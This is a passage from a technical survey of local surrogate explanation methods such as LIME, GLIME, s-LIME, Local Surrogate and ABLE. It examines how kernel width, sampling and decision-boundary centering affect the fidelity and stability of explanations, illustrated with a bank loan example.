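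Kopper doubts that fit is a suitable criterion, because many surrogates fit extremely well when the kernel is extremely narrow. A search for the best fit could therefore shrink the neighborhood until the explanation covers almost nothing. OptiLIME avoids this by penalizing any fit better than a target set by the user. This target determines how far the neighborhood extends, and it can't be derived from the data. Visani and colleagues consider 0.9 reasonable and suggest lowering it if the explanation is too unstable, but they warn that a lower target makes the explanation more global.

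R² itself is also a problem, because it need not rise as the kernel narrows. Visani and colleagues expect the fit to improve because any differentiable function looks more like a straight line at close range. The error does shrink, but R² measures the error relative to the total variation, which shrinks too.

For an applicant who owes 4,000 euros, the bank model's score is exactly at the point where it stops rising with debt and starts falling. The slope is +0.02 below that point and about −0.043 above it. If the samples form a normal cloud centered on 4,000, the best line through them has an R² of about 0.27. Halving the kernel width halves both the line's errors and the variation in the score, so R² stays at 0.27. Narrowing the kernel can therefore make the surrogate's absolute error arbitrarily small, but it can't raise R² to 0.9. At a smooth peak, R² is even lower, close to zero, because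 the best line is flat.

R² can also rise again at larger widths. Suppose the black box's output increases steadily with income apart from small ripples. A line fits well on the side of one ripple, badly over two or three ripples, and well again over the whole range of incomes. Several widths would then have an R² of 0.9, and OptiLIME's search might return any of them. The function it maximizes doesn't include stability, so the search can't use stability to choose among these widths. OptiLIME accounts for stability only by assuming that wider kernels are more stable.

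A low R² at the chosen width is still a useful warning that a linear explanation misses much of what the black box does there. But a high R² at two widths gives no reason to prefer either. In Kopper's simulation with one bend, choosing the smallest stable width would give a value near 0.1, while choosing the widest acceptable fit would give the largest width that still meets the target for fit. Both methods require the user to set a threshold.

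### Later attempts and current practice

Bladen, Cutler and colleagues, in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, tested LIME on a model of an AND gate with three features, each between −1 and 1. The model outputs 1 if the first two features both exceed −1/3, and 0 otherwise. So the first feature matters only when the second is above −1/3, and a local explanation should reflect this. Near its default settings, LIME assigned the first feature similar importance whether the second was above or below −1/3.

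They then tried widths from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between data points, and the smaller widths showed the difference more clearly. Using fewer bins also reduced the variance somewhat. They could recognize the better widths only because they had built the AND gate themselves, and they conclude that no widely accepted criterion exists for real problems where the structure is unknown. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width for a highly non-linear black box, but likewise considers it difficult, if not impossible, to specify a reasonable width when the shape of the black box is unclear.

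Laugel and colleagues tried tuning the width once per dataset. On the two crescents, they reduced it from the default of about 1.06 to 0.5. This made LIME's line more local, but the line still did not properly follow the nearby part of the decision boundary.

Knab and colleagues list only a few methods that adjust the weighting automatically, including OptiLIME and Kernel-LIME, which adapts the kernel while it fits the surrogate. They found no available code for about half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME, so it is hard to say whether any automatic width beats the others.

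Another option is to make the explanation less sensitive to the width. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations at 5,000 random pairs of widths. Its Bayesian surrogate changed less than LIME's only when supplied with prior knowledge about the features, which does not depend on the width.

Some recent work takes the width as given and improves the surrogate instead. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compares LIME with two alternatives, LEMON and its own HF-LIME, at the default width and at five fixed widths between 0.1 and 4. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's, and LEMON's was 47 percent lower. These figures help someone who has already chosen a width compare surrogates, but they cannot be used to rank widths, because each width defines a different neighborhood to fit.

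*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) drops the assumption that a right level of locality exists and proposes that users explore a range of levels. LIME's default sampling for tabular data does not depend on the kernel width, so users can keep the same 5,000 black-box predictions for every width and recompute only the weights and the regression. Repeating this with a few fresh sets of samples would show at which widths the coefficients become unstable. For the refused applicant, the bank could report that a slightly larger debt would raise her score a little, although larger debts generally lower scores across its customers.

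## Sampling near the instance instead of down-weighting distant samples

Reusing the same 5,000 predictions for every kernel width works only while enough of them keep some weight. If the kernel narrows while the samples stay spread out, nearly all of them lose their influence on the surrogate. With image masks, the explanation's coefficients can then shrink to zero.

### How the coefficients collapse

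In an image with 20 superpixels, a uniform mask keeps or removes each one with equal probability, so it removes 10 on average. If the squared distance is the number k of removed superpixels, the weight is exp(−k/σ²). With σ = 0.5, each removed superpixel multiplies the weight by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018.

| Parts removed | Share of uniform masks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.018 |
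| 3 | 0.11% | 0.000006 |
| 10 | 17.6% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The mean weight is ((1 + e⁻⁴)/2)²⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. About 70 percent of it comes from the mask that removes nothing, which appears about once in a million draws.

A run of 1,000 masks is therefore unlikely to include any with enough weight to affect the fit. The closest one typically lacks three parts and has a weight of six in a million. If removing those three parts lowers the predicted probability by 0.5, the surrogate needs three coefficients that add up to 0.5 to reproduce the drop. Those coefficients add at least 0.083 to the loss through the ridge penalty at λ = 1, the default that *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) uses with 1,000 samples. Leaving the drop unexplained adds only 0.0000015, so the fitted coefficients are around three millionths. LIME's software also adds the unaltered image with weight 1, but a single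 image can only determine the intercept.

This collapse depends on which distance is used. Tan and colleagues, who traced LIME's instability to it, used Euclidean distance, as the 2016 paper recommends for images, and kept the width at 0.25. With those settings, a mask that lacks just one part has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. The weights stay far larger under the library's default cosine distance, so the default image explainer does not collapse this way. Neither does the default text explainer. Its width of 25 is equivalent to 0.25 because the code multiplies text distances by 100, as Mardaoui and Garreau confirm. The users at risk are those who switch to Euclidean distance or narrow the kernel to get a more local explanation.

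One option is to widen the kernel again. The documentation of DEEL's LIME explainer warns that all similarities fall close to zero if the width is not adjusted to the input size. *LEMON* (2026) divides the samples' distances by their interquartile range, so the weights adapt to their spread. Both approaches keep the regression working, but they make the locality of the explanation depend on the samples.

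Tan and colleagues found that removing the penalty made LIME only somewhat more stable, because too few samples had meaningful weight to determine the coefficients. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues that unpenalized LIME tends to a sensible limit as σ goes to zero, where each coefficient is the change in output from removing that part alone. But this limit assumes a regression over all possible masks. With 20 parts, a random sampler draws the mask that removes only one particular part about once in a million tries.

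### Moving the weights into the sampler

The remedy is to draw close masks in the first place. A uniform sampler gives every mask the same probability, so multiplying by the weight makes each mask's probability proportional to exp(−k/σ²). That expression is a product with one factor per part, 1 for a part that stays and e^(−1/σ²) for a part that goes. The parts are therefore independent, and each is removed with probability

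p = e^(−1/σ²) / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

For σ = 0.5, p is 1.8 percent. Of 1,000 masks drawn this way, about 700 remove nothing, 255 remove one superpixel and 50 remove more. Each superpixel is missing from about 18 samples, and all samples have equal weight. The ridge penalty now shrinks the coefficients by only about 5 percent.

The two procedures match exactly only if λ is divided by the mean weight, which multiplies the penalty by about 730,000 and brings back the collapse. The new sampler avoids the collapse because the user drops the weights and leaves λ at 1. The difference between the procedures disappears as the number of samples grows without limit, because the fixed penalty becomes negligible beside the growing sum of squared errors.

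Gaudel and colleagues proved in 2022 that there is always a sampling distribution that reproduces LIME's expected loss without weights. They warned that using it may be impractical, because a general distribution over masks for d parts requires storing 2ᵈ probabilities. The kernel above avoids this because it factors. Cosine distance does not factor, but it depends only on the number of missing parts, so one can draw that number first and then choose which parts to remove at random.

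The gain is just as large for numerical features. In the earlier table, for an applicant who is average on every feature, the effective sample size with ten columns and a kernel width of 0.5 was about six out of 5,000. Sampling from a normal distribution centered on her, with 45 percent of the customer base's standard deviation in each column, covers the same neighborhood with an effective sample size of the full 5,000.

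An image example shows how much the explanation depends on the neighborhood. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise, and the shape covers p superpixels. *What does LIME really see in images?* found that LIME gives each of these superpixels a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), or 0.06 when p is five. With uniformly sampled masks, hiding one of the five rarely changes the output because at least one of the other four is usually hidden already. With the local sampler at σ = 0.5, each coefficient is about 0.93, since hiding any one of the five from an intact image changes the output.

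At such a small width, though, random sampling is hardly needed. More than four fifths of the altered images are missing exactly one superpixel, so a user could learn nearly the same thing from 21 queries, one with the intact image and one with each superpixel removed in turn.

### GLIME

Tan and colleagues built GLIME on this replacement of weights by sampling. Its general form is

w = argmin over v of E[ π(z′) · ℓ(f(z), g(z′)) ] + λR(v)

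where z′ comes from a distribution P that the user chooses, ℓ measures the error, R is the penalty and v holds the surrogate's coefficients. Uniform masks with the exponential kernel give LIME. Independent removals with π = 1 give the sampler derived above, which they call GLIME-Binomial. The same formula covers KernelSHAP, a method for estimating each feature's contribution under axioms from game theory, which keeps LIME's masks but uses different weights and no penalty. It also covers SmoothGrad, which adds normal noise to an image and averages the black box's gradients.

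Tan and colleagues bound how many samples are enough to bring the coefficients within ε of their limit with probability 1 − δ. For GLIME-Binomial, the number grows like

ε⁻² · d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

In the appendix, the bound for LIME is the same expression times 2^(4d), a factor of about 10²⁴ for 20 parts. The theorem in the main text prints a larger bound. The paper describes this difference as exponentially faster convergence, but both bounds give sufficient sample sizes, so LIME might need far fewer samples than its bound. A better argument is that a uniform sampler needs about 2ᵈ draws to hit a particular single-removal mask, which is a million for 20 parts and 10¹⁵ for 50.

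GLIME can also perturb the instance with noise instead of masks. GLIME-Gauss adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, and two variants use Laplace or uniform noise, so none of them needs a fill-in value for removed parts. Masks restrict LIME to the corners of a box between the instance and the fill-in image. With a single feature there are only two corners, so LIME returns the slope of the line between them, regardless of how the black box behaves on the other side of the instance. Noise produces samples on both sides, but it also changes what the coefficients mean. They now describe the effect of slightly changing a superpixel's brightness, for example, rather than removing it, and a classifier's output may change a lot in one case and hardly at all in the other.

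Tan and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet18 and a small Swin-Transformer for 100 ImageNet images from 100 random classes. LIME's samples were about 0.7 times the norm of the image's pixel vector away from the original image, which is roughly the distance produced by blacking out half the picture.

The stability test ran each method with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels using the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At σ = 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. If an image has 40 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.33, so LIME's lists would be only slightly more consistent than random ones. GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

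| σ | Binomial, 128 samples | Binomial, 1,024 samples | Gauss, 128 samples | Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.865 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are suspicious. By the formula in the paper, each part is removed with a probability of about one in ten million at σ = 0.25. The 1,024 masks would then almost always produce 1,024 copies of the unaltered image, so every seed would give the same explanation. The GLIME-Gauss columns don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that local sampling stabilizes explanations. However, as *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* points out, a stable explanation may still misrepresent the black box around the input.

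GLIME also had a consistently higher R² than LIME, whose R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. But each R² was computed on the method's own samples, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the fit and the difficulty of the neighborhood. Tan and colleagues separately tested the noise-based variants in balls of various radii and found that fidelity peaked at radii larger than σ. This is expected geometrically, because normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d features puts samples at a distance of about σ√d from the instance. To get a suitable σ for a given radius, a user has to divide the radius by √d.

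Participants also rated explanations from GLIME and LIME on a scale of 1 to 5, with ten people in each of two tests. When the network was right, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. When the network was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them see why, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. The gap in the second test is large, but the groups were small, and an explanation can match people's intuition without reflecting how the network made its prediction.

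LEMON, a separate method by Collaris, Gajane and colleagues, applies the same idea to tabular data. According to *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (2025), it samples uniformly within a ball around the instance and still fits a linear surrogate. Because the surrogate is linear, the 47 percent reduction in error that *Beyond Linear Surrogates* measured for LEMON can't come from a more flexible surrogate. The gain varies a lot. In two examples from Collaris and colleagues, each scored on 50,000 points around the instance, the error fell from 0.367 to 0.065 in one and only from 0.067 to 0.063 in the other.

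### s-LIME and the apparent conflict between locality and fidelity

Gaudel and colleagues saw LIME get worse as they narrowed the neighborhood, even though a smaller neighborhood should be easier to fit with a line. They explained a random forest trained on a dataset of wines, with binning off. At a kernel width of 0.1, all coefficients were zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines they plotted, the surrogate never accounted for more than about 60 percent of the variation in the forest's outputs.

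They attribute the problem to LIME generating its samples without regard to σ and using σ only afterwards, to weight them. At a width of 0.1, almost all the weight fell on the wine being explained, which left the regression with one useful data point. Locality and fidelity therefore only seem to conflict. The fit got worse because LIME had too little data near the wine, not because the forest was harder to approximate there.

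Masks make this worse because they are discrete, so no mask lies between the intact image and an image with one part missing. Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME (Smoothed LIME) therefore lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to S-LIME, which Knab and colleagues list as a way to estimate how many samples a stable explanation needs.) For images and time series, s-LIME draws each entry uniformly between 1 − σ and 1. An entry of 0.9 blends 90 percent of the original part with 10 percent of a black image or a flat series. For tables, s-LIME adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the instance. It gives all samples equal weight.

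As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of the black box at the instance, if that gradient exists. This method can't be used on text, because an input can't contain a fraction of a word. GLIME-Binomial does work on text, and Tan and colleagues found it more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews. ELI5 has a simpler option that limits how many words its text sampler replaces, which keeps the generated texts closer to the original.

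Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods, each at the σ that gave it the best average R² on the test instances. The table shows some of those scores.

| Data | Black box | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar10 (images) | AlexNet | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| MNIST (images) | VGG16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FordA (time series) | ResNet | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Compas (table) | Small neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
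| Compas (table) | Decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Diabetes (table) | Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The s-LIME paper concludes that s-LIME is strictly more faithful than LIME except on piecewise constant models such as trees, although VGG16 on MNIST is also a small exception. These R² values again come from different neighborhoods, so a better test uses black boxes whose important features are known. For a logistic regression on Compas, s-LIME found all of these features and LIME found 52 percent. For a decision tree on the same data, s-LIME found 66 percent and LIME found 65 percent.

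The best σ also varied between instances. With the same ResNet, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three time series. At 0.0001, no part of the series fades by more than a hundredth of a percent, so the fit is excellent but covers only a tiny region. Local sampling makes small neighborhoods technically feasible, but the user still has to choose a width.

### Flat regions and unrealistic inputs

The bank's model in the running example consists of several hundred trees, so its output is constant between one split and the next. If σ is small enough, every sample gets the same output, and s-LIME correctly returns zero for every feature. Gaudel and colleagues call such explanations mathematically consistent but useless, and suggest a larger σ or a surrogate made of rules. A user who sees only zeros from LIME can't tell whether the model's output is constant near the instance or the penalty has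 shrunk the coefficients to zero, but could find out by refitting with local samples.

A smooth model can also be nearly flat around the instance. Suppose it gives an applicant a 1 percent chance of repayment, and no small change in income or debt moves that figure noticeably. A local surrogate will fit well but have tiny coefficients, from which she can't learn what would get her the loan. If the bank's system returns only "accept" or "refuse", every nearby sample gets the same answer and the coefficients are exactly zero. To address this, Laugel and colleagues sample around the decision boundary instead of around the applicant.

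Nearby samples can also be impossible. If the noise in age has a standard deviation of six years, a quarter of the samples around a 22-year-old applicant are under 18. Independent noise, like marginal sampling, can also produce samples whose age and years of employment don't match. A smaller σ reduces these errors but runs into the flat steps sooner. In images, normal noise adds a grain that photographs in the training data may not have. Ademi and Noppel (2026) warn that explanations based on inputs outside the data distribution may capture undefined or irrelevant behavior of the black box. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) describes the black box's training distribution as the ideal source for the neighborhood, but notes that this distribution is usually out of reach for images.

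## Neighborhoods centered on the decision boundary

Laugel and colleagues move the samples to the decision boundary because they think a local surrogate should approximate the part of the boundary that matters for the prediction. Samples drawn around the instance may miss that part, so a method should find it before drawing any samples.

Moving the center changes what the coefficients mean. In the running example, extra debt raises the applicant's score slightly, but never above 0.46, so changing her debt alone cannot get her the loan. Suppose the nearest applicant whom the model accepts earns 2,700 euros instead of 2,400, and more debt lowers the score at that income. A surrogate fitted there gives debt a negative coefficient, while one fitted around the original applicant gives it a positive coefficient, and both describe the model correctly. The original applicant probably wants the first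 explanation, because it concerns the decision she hopes to change. A customer whose interest rate depends on the score itself would want the second.

### Locally and globally influential features

Laugel and colleagues call a feature globally influential if it affects predictions across the whole dataset, and locally influential if it does so only in small parts of the input space. In a decision tree, features near the root are more global, while those that appear only near the leaves are local. Laugel and colleagues claim that global features obscure local ones in LIME's explanations because LIME samples the whole input space.

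*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) supports this claim with an experiment on synthetic data with eight features and a known decision tree. For an instance in one of the leaves, LIME selected the features behind the tree's global splits when its samples were spread as widely as the training data. With a tenth of that spread, it selected the three features that matter locally. Sampling more narrowly around the instance was enough in this case, but Laugel and colleagues doubt that this works in general, because the instance may be the wrong center at any width.

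### Three instances, three similar lines

Their demonstration uses 1,000 points from half-moons, the two interlocking crescents. The black box is a random forest with a test AUC of 0.93. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Laugel and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings on three instances scattered across the crescents. For each one they drew the surrogate's decision boundary, the line where its output is 0.5. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary takes a different direction near each instance and is generally much steeper than LIME's lines. Near one instance, the closest part of the forest's boundary slopes downward, while LIME's line slopes upward. The lines resemble the overall division between the crescents, as one would expect when every instance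 gets samples from the same distribution.

### The LocalFid score

To measure the mismatch, they use the score mentioned earlier, which tests the surrogate in a ball around the instance:

LocalFid(x, g) = Acc( f(z), g(z) ), with z drawn uniformly from V_x

Acc is an accuracy measure, here AUC, and V_x is the ball. Its radius, r_fid, is a fraction of the largest distance between x and any instance in the dataset. On the crescents, a map of the scores at r_fid = 0.3 showed that LIME scored poorly where the boundary departs from its overall direction.

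AUC depends only on how the surrogate ranks points, so adding a constant to all of the surrogate's outputs doesn't change the AUC. If the score is computed from those raw outputs, a linear surrogate with the right slope but the wrong intercept can score 1. That is tolerable when the explanation consists of coefficients, but a surrogate can then score perfectly while accepting people the bank refuses.

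AUC is also undefined if all points in the ball belong to one class, so with a small radius, only instances close to the boundary can get a score. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius can be too small to reach the boundary, but don't explain how they handle such instances when averaging.

### Growing Spheres

They find the boundary with Growing Spheres, a search algorithm that Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) had developed as a standalone explanation method in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*. It needs only the predicted class of each point it generates, not training data or probabilities. The features must be on the same scale. The user sets a starting radius η and a number of points n.

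1. Draw n points in a ball of radius η around x.
2. If the model puts any of them in the other class, halve η and draw again. Repeat until the whole ball has the same class as x.
3. Draw n points in the shell between η and 2η, then in the shell between 2η and 3η, and so on, until some point gets the other class.
4. Return the closest such point.

The printed pseudocode differs from this description. It moves the shell outward before drawing the first points, so it skips the region between η and 2η. If step 2 halved the radius, the previous draw had found points of the other class in that region. The order is probably a misprint, but implementing the pseudocode literally would give a point farther away than necessary.

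The search also gets harder as the number of features grows, because random directions rarely point straight at the boundary. For a flat boundary and 10,000 points per shell, the first crossing found is only about a tenth farther away than the nearest one with 10 features, but roughly five to eight times as far with the 784 pixels of a small image. If the boundary is curved, the search can end up on an unrepresentative stretch. On a flat boundary, the extra distance doesn't harm the surrogate because the slope is the same everywhere.

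In its second stage, the original method makes the result easier to read by setting features back to their original values one at a time, smallest change first, for as long as the point keeps its new class. Laugel and colleagues applied this to a random forest that predicts from 58 features whether an online article will be shared more than 1,400 times. One article predicted to be unpopular needed changes in only two features to be classed as popular. The least popular article it referenced had to have 2,016 more shares, and a measure of its keywords' popularity had to rise by 913. Across the test set, 80 percent of articles needed changes in nine features or fewer.

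### Local Surrogate and its results

Local Surrogate (LS) uses only the first stage. It draws N points uniformly from a ball of radius r around x_border, the point that Growing Spheres returns. The black box labels these points, and LS fits a surrogate to them without weighting them.

Laugel and colleagues compared LS with LIME at its default width and with LIME-K, which tunes LIME's kernel width for each dataset. Besides the crescents, they used four public datasets, on breast cancer, credit card default, online news and tennis matches. The black box for each of these four was a random forest of 200 trees. LS used r = 0.3 throughout. The table gives the average LocalFid over the test instances, followed by the standard deviations (SD).

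| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | LS | SD, LIME | SD, LIME-K | SD, LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

LS has the highest average and the smallest spread on every dataset. The paper reports that LS beats both versions of LIME by 0.08 to 0.18, but that range holds only against default LIME. Against LIME-K, the advantage ranges from 0.01 on the crescents to 0.15 on credit and tennis. On tennis, LIME-K's tuned width did worse than the default width, even though a search over widths could have kept the default. Either the tuning used a different criterion or different data, or the gap is noise.

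The evaluation radius for the crescents is also unclear, because the text gives r_fid = 0.2 and the table's caption gives 0.05. For the other four datasets, both give 0.05.

A bigger problem is that LS differs from LIME-K in two ways. It centers the neighborhood on the decision boundary, and it draws samples from a small ball instead of down-weighting distant samples. Tan and colleagues later showed how much the second change can achieve by itself. The comparison of LS with LIME-K has no control that samples uniformly from a small ball around x, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from centering on the boundary.

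The choice of score strengthens this concern. At r_fid = 0.05, a ball around x contains both classes only if the boundary passes very close to x. x_border is then usually close to x too, so the two centers nearly coincide. The experiment therefore probably tests the effect of local sampling more than the effect of moving the center. The boundary argument matters most for instances far from the boundary, and a score with such a small radius excludes nearly all of them.

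### How wide, and which stretch

Poyiadzi and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2018 paper, credit the method with clearly defining which part of the boundary is relevant, but point out that it leaves the size of the ball undefined. In LS's favor, a single radius beat a width tuned separately for each dataset, but the radius still affects the explanation, especially for tree ensembles.

A tree ensemble's decision boundary is shaped like a staircase because each split uses a single feature. If the ball contains only one step, only one feature separates the two classes there, and the surrogate gives every other feature a coefficient near zero. The applicant would then be told that income alone determines the decision. A wider ball contains several steps, so the surrogate spreads the weight among several features. If the ball is very wide, the surrogate again describes the bank's customers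 in general.

If the ball is small, the applicant may also lie outside the neighborhood. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg require the region of a local explanation to contain the instance, and an LS explanation does not meet this requirement when x is farther than r from x_border. The surrogate can then be accurate throughout its region without matching the model's output for the applicant.

Poyiadzi and colleagues also warn that one boundary point may not be enough. Suppose the bank accepts anyone who earns at least 2,700 euros or has held her job for at least twenty months. Our applicant earns 2,400 euros and has held her job for fourteen months. If 300 euros and six months count as equal distances, which threshold Growing Spheres finds first is random. With a small ball, one run of LS can then explain the refusal entirely by income and another entirely by employment.

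Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, found evidence of such ties in ordinary LIME, which doesn't search for the boundary. They measured how much explanations varied between runs for 1,000 instances from each of two datasets, one on diabetes and one synthetic. They then tested the rule that an explanation is stable if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5 percent farther away than the nearest. They report a precision of 89.2 percent and a recall of 95.1 percent, averaged over the two datasets and over LIME and KernelSHAP, but their confusion matrices give averages nearer 92 and 91 percent. The cutoff for "stable" was ten times higher on the synthetic data, and they chose both cutoffs after looking at the distributions.

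Their explanation is that each run samples a different subset of the nearby boundary points, each with its own tangent. If this is right, ties should affect LS more than LIME, since LS uses a single point. Running Growing Spheres with several seeds would reveal the problem, and the bank could report an explanation for each stretch of boundary the runs find.

Counting the stretches automatically is harder. Madaan and colleagues counted the boundary points within 5 percent of the nearest distance and got an average of 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary on the diabetes data. But they also got 3.67 for a logistic regression, whose flat boundary has only one nearest point, so the count evidently includes several points from the same stretch.

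The same paper proposes a compromise, MVG-LIME, which keeps the samples around the instance and uses the boundary only to set their spread. Features with large coefficients at the nearest boundary point are sampled more widely. On the diabetes data, this halved the variation in feature rankings between runs, from 0.176 to 0.087, although the coefficients of the top two features became slightly less stable. The paper tunes the method's scaling constant to 2 on one dataset and 18 on the other.

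### Unrealistic crossings and models without a boundary

The nearest point across the decision boundary may not look like a real case. Laugel and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell handwritten eights from nines, with an AUC of 0.98, and looked for the nearest image that the model put in the other class. The resulting images were not proper digits. In one example, the model classified the image as an eight, but the researchers thought a person would still see the original nine with some noise added.

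They accept such points because they aim to explain the classifier, whether or not it is right about the world. An engineer looking for weaknesses benefits from learning that noise changes the classifier's prediction from nine to eight. The refused applicant gains little from a boundary she could reach only with feature values no real customer could have, and an LS surrogate draws all its samples around that part of the boundary. A search restricted to plausible inputs would help her, but the 2017 paper leaves such restrictions to future work.

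Regression models have no decision boundary, but a user can create one by choosing a threshold, such as 5,000 bicycle rentals a day, and then explain what separates days above it from days below it. The explanation then depends on the threshold as well as on the model. The bank's explanations also depend on its threshold, though this is easier to overlook. If the bank raises its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6, the boundary moves, and LS may give the applicant a different explanation even though the model and her score haven't changed.

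### ABLE: pairs on either side

*ABLE* (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation) replaces the single boundary point with many. It relies on adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that search for the smallest change to an input that flips a model's prediction.

The method first adds random noise to x to create a set of neighbors within a radius r. It then attacks each neighbor until the prediction flips, and attacks the resulting point until the prediction flips back. The two attacked points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to all these pairs and their class labels. When there are more than two classes, the second attack must return the prediction to the original class, since two points separated by a flip to a third class would not bracket the same boundary.

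With 150 neighbors, the surrogate learns from 300 points, half on each side of the decision boundary, which guarantees the balance that a cloud around x lacks. Using a separate crossing for each neighbor also partly answers the objection about single points. However, if the neighbors split between the bank's income threshold and its employment threshold, the surrogate has to approximate both with one straight boundary. That boundary would credit both features, which is closer to the truth than crediting only one, but it would match neither threshold exactly.

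*ABLE* tests three types of neural network on each of six public datasets, for 18 models in total. It explains 100 test instances per dataset and repeats the procedure with ten random seeds. Fidelity is the R² between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's. Stability is the overlap between the top five features for an instance and those for a slightly perturbed copy. One of the competing methods, CALIME, is designed to preserve causal relations between features.

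| Method | Needs gradients | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | yes | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with etDF | yes | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| ABLE with FGSM | yes | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | no | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| CALIME | no | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| US-LIME | no | 0.516 | 0.880 |
| LIME | no | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | no | 0.502 | 0.903 |

Some version of ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 models. But three of the four attacks use the network's gradients, which are unavailable to a user who can only query the model. The fourth, HopSkipJump, needs only queries, and with it ABLE had higher fidelity than every competitor on 12 of the 18 models. Five of the six models where it did not were TabNet, one of the three network types. It took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME, and its stability was no better than GLIME's.

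*ABLE* also describes the FGSM version as needing only 300 queries, compared with 5,000 for LIME. The 300 counts only the training points. The attacks also need gradient computations, and they repeat with a larger budget whenever the first attempt fails to flip the prediction.

The fidelity scores in the table are hard to compare because each method's R² was measured on its own neighborhood. ABLE was tested on a ball of radius 0.2, and LIME on a much wider cloud. The tests used to choose ABLE's radius have the same weakness. Fidelity fell from 0.908 to 0.890 as the radius grew from 0.2 to 1, but the test region grew as well.

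ABLE's high scores are also surprising because its surrogate is fitted only to class labels at the boundary, which contain no information about how quickly the network's probability changes around x. If the network's output in the ball ranges from 0.30 to 0.34, a surrogate with a perfect boundary could still return 0.05 everywhere and get a very poor R². An average near 0.9 would mean that the logistic curve happens to have the right steepness for most instances. Comparing predicted classes on a shared region would test the boundary more directly.

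Adversarial pairs can also be as unrealistic as the noisy digits. The experiments encode categories as numbers, for example one integer per category, and an attack can stop at any value between them. In mushroom data, a pair may bracket the boundary at a cap shape 40 percent of the way from one category to the next. Minimal attacks follow the direction that flips the model's prediction fastest, whether or not the resulting inputs are realistic.

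### US-LIME: near the boundary and near the instance

*US-LIME* (Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan, 2024) aims to sample close to both x and the decision boundary. It is named after uncertainty sampling, which favors points the model is unsure about. According to Knab and colleagues, the method generates samples in advance and then concentrates on those near the boundary. According to *ABLE*, US-LIME uses the predicted probabilities to score how close each sample is to the boundary, and also filters samples by distance from x. In the loan example, it would favor hypothetical applicants who resemble ours and have scores near 0.5, then fit a linear surrogate to them.

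This works well for an applicant at 0.44, since many similar customers score close to 0.5. For an applicant at 0.01, the samples near her and the samples near the boundary may have no one in common, so at least one of the two requirements must be relaxed. The method also needs probabilities, so it can't be used on a system that returns only "accept" or "refuse". LS and ABLE with HopSkipJump still work on such a system.

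Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan report higher fidelity than LIME, LS and two other variants, with less computing time than LS. They also report that fidelity doesn't depend on the kernel width, which they count as a strength. This is convenient, but it suggests that the filters now determine the neighborhood. If so, their settings should be examined as closely as the kernel width used to be.

In *ABLE*'s experiments, US-LIME's average fidelity was barely higher than LIME's, and US-LIME beat LIME on only 8 of the 18 models. It did better on all three models for the car dataset and worse on all three for breast cancer. The different test regions complicate this comparison too, because a model's output often changes fastest near its boundary, which makes that region harder to fit.

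### When a straight boundary is good enough

LS, ABLE and US-LIME all use a straight boundary as the explanation. If there are two features and the model's boundary curves like a circle of radius ρ, the tangent line misclassifies about r / (3πρ) of the points in a small ball of radius r centered on the boundary. That share is about 3 percent when r is 0.3ρ, and halving r halves it. A straight line therefore fits a smooth boundary better as the ball shrinks. But the boundary of a tree ensemble is a staircase, and no straight line fits at a corner between two steps, however small the ball.

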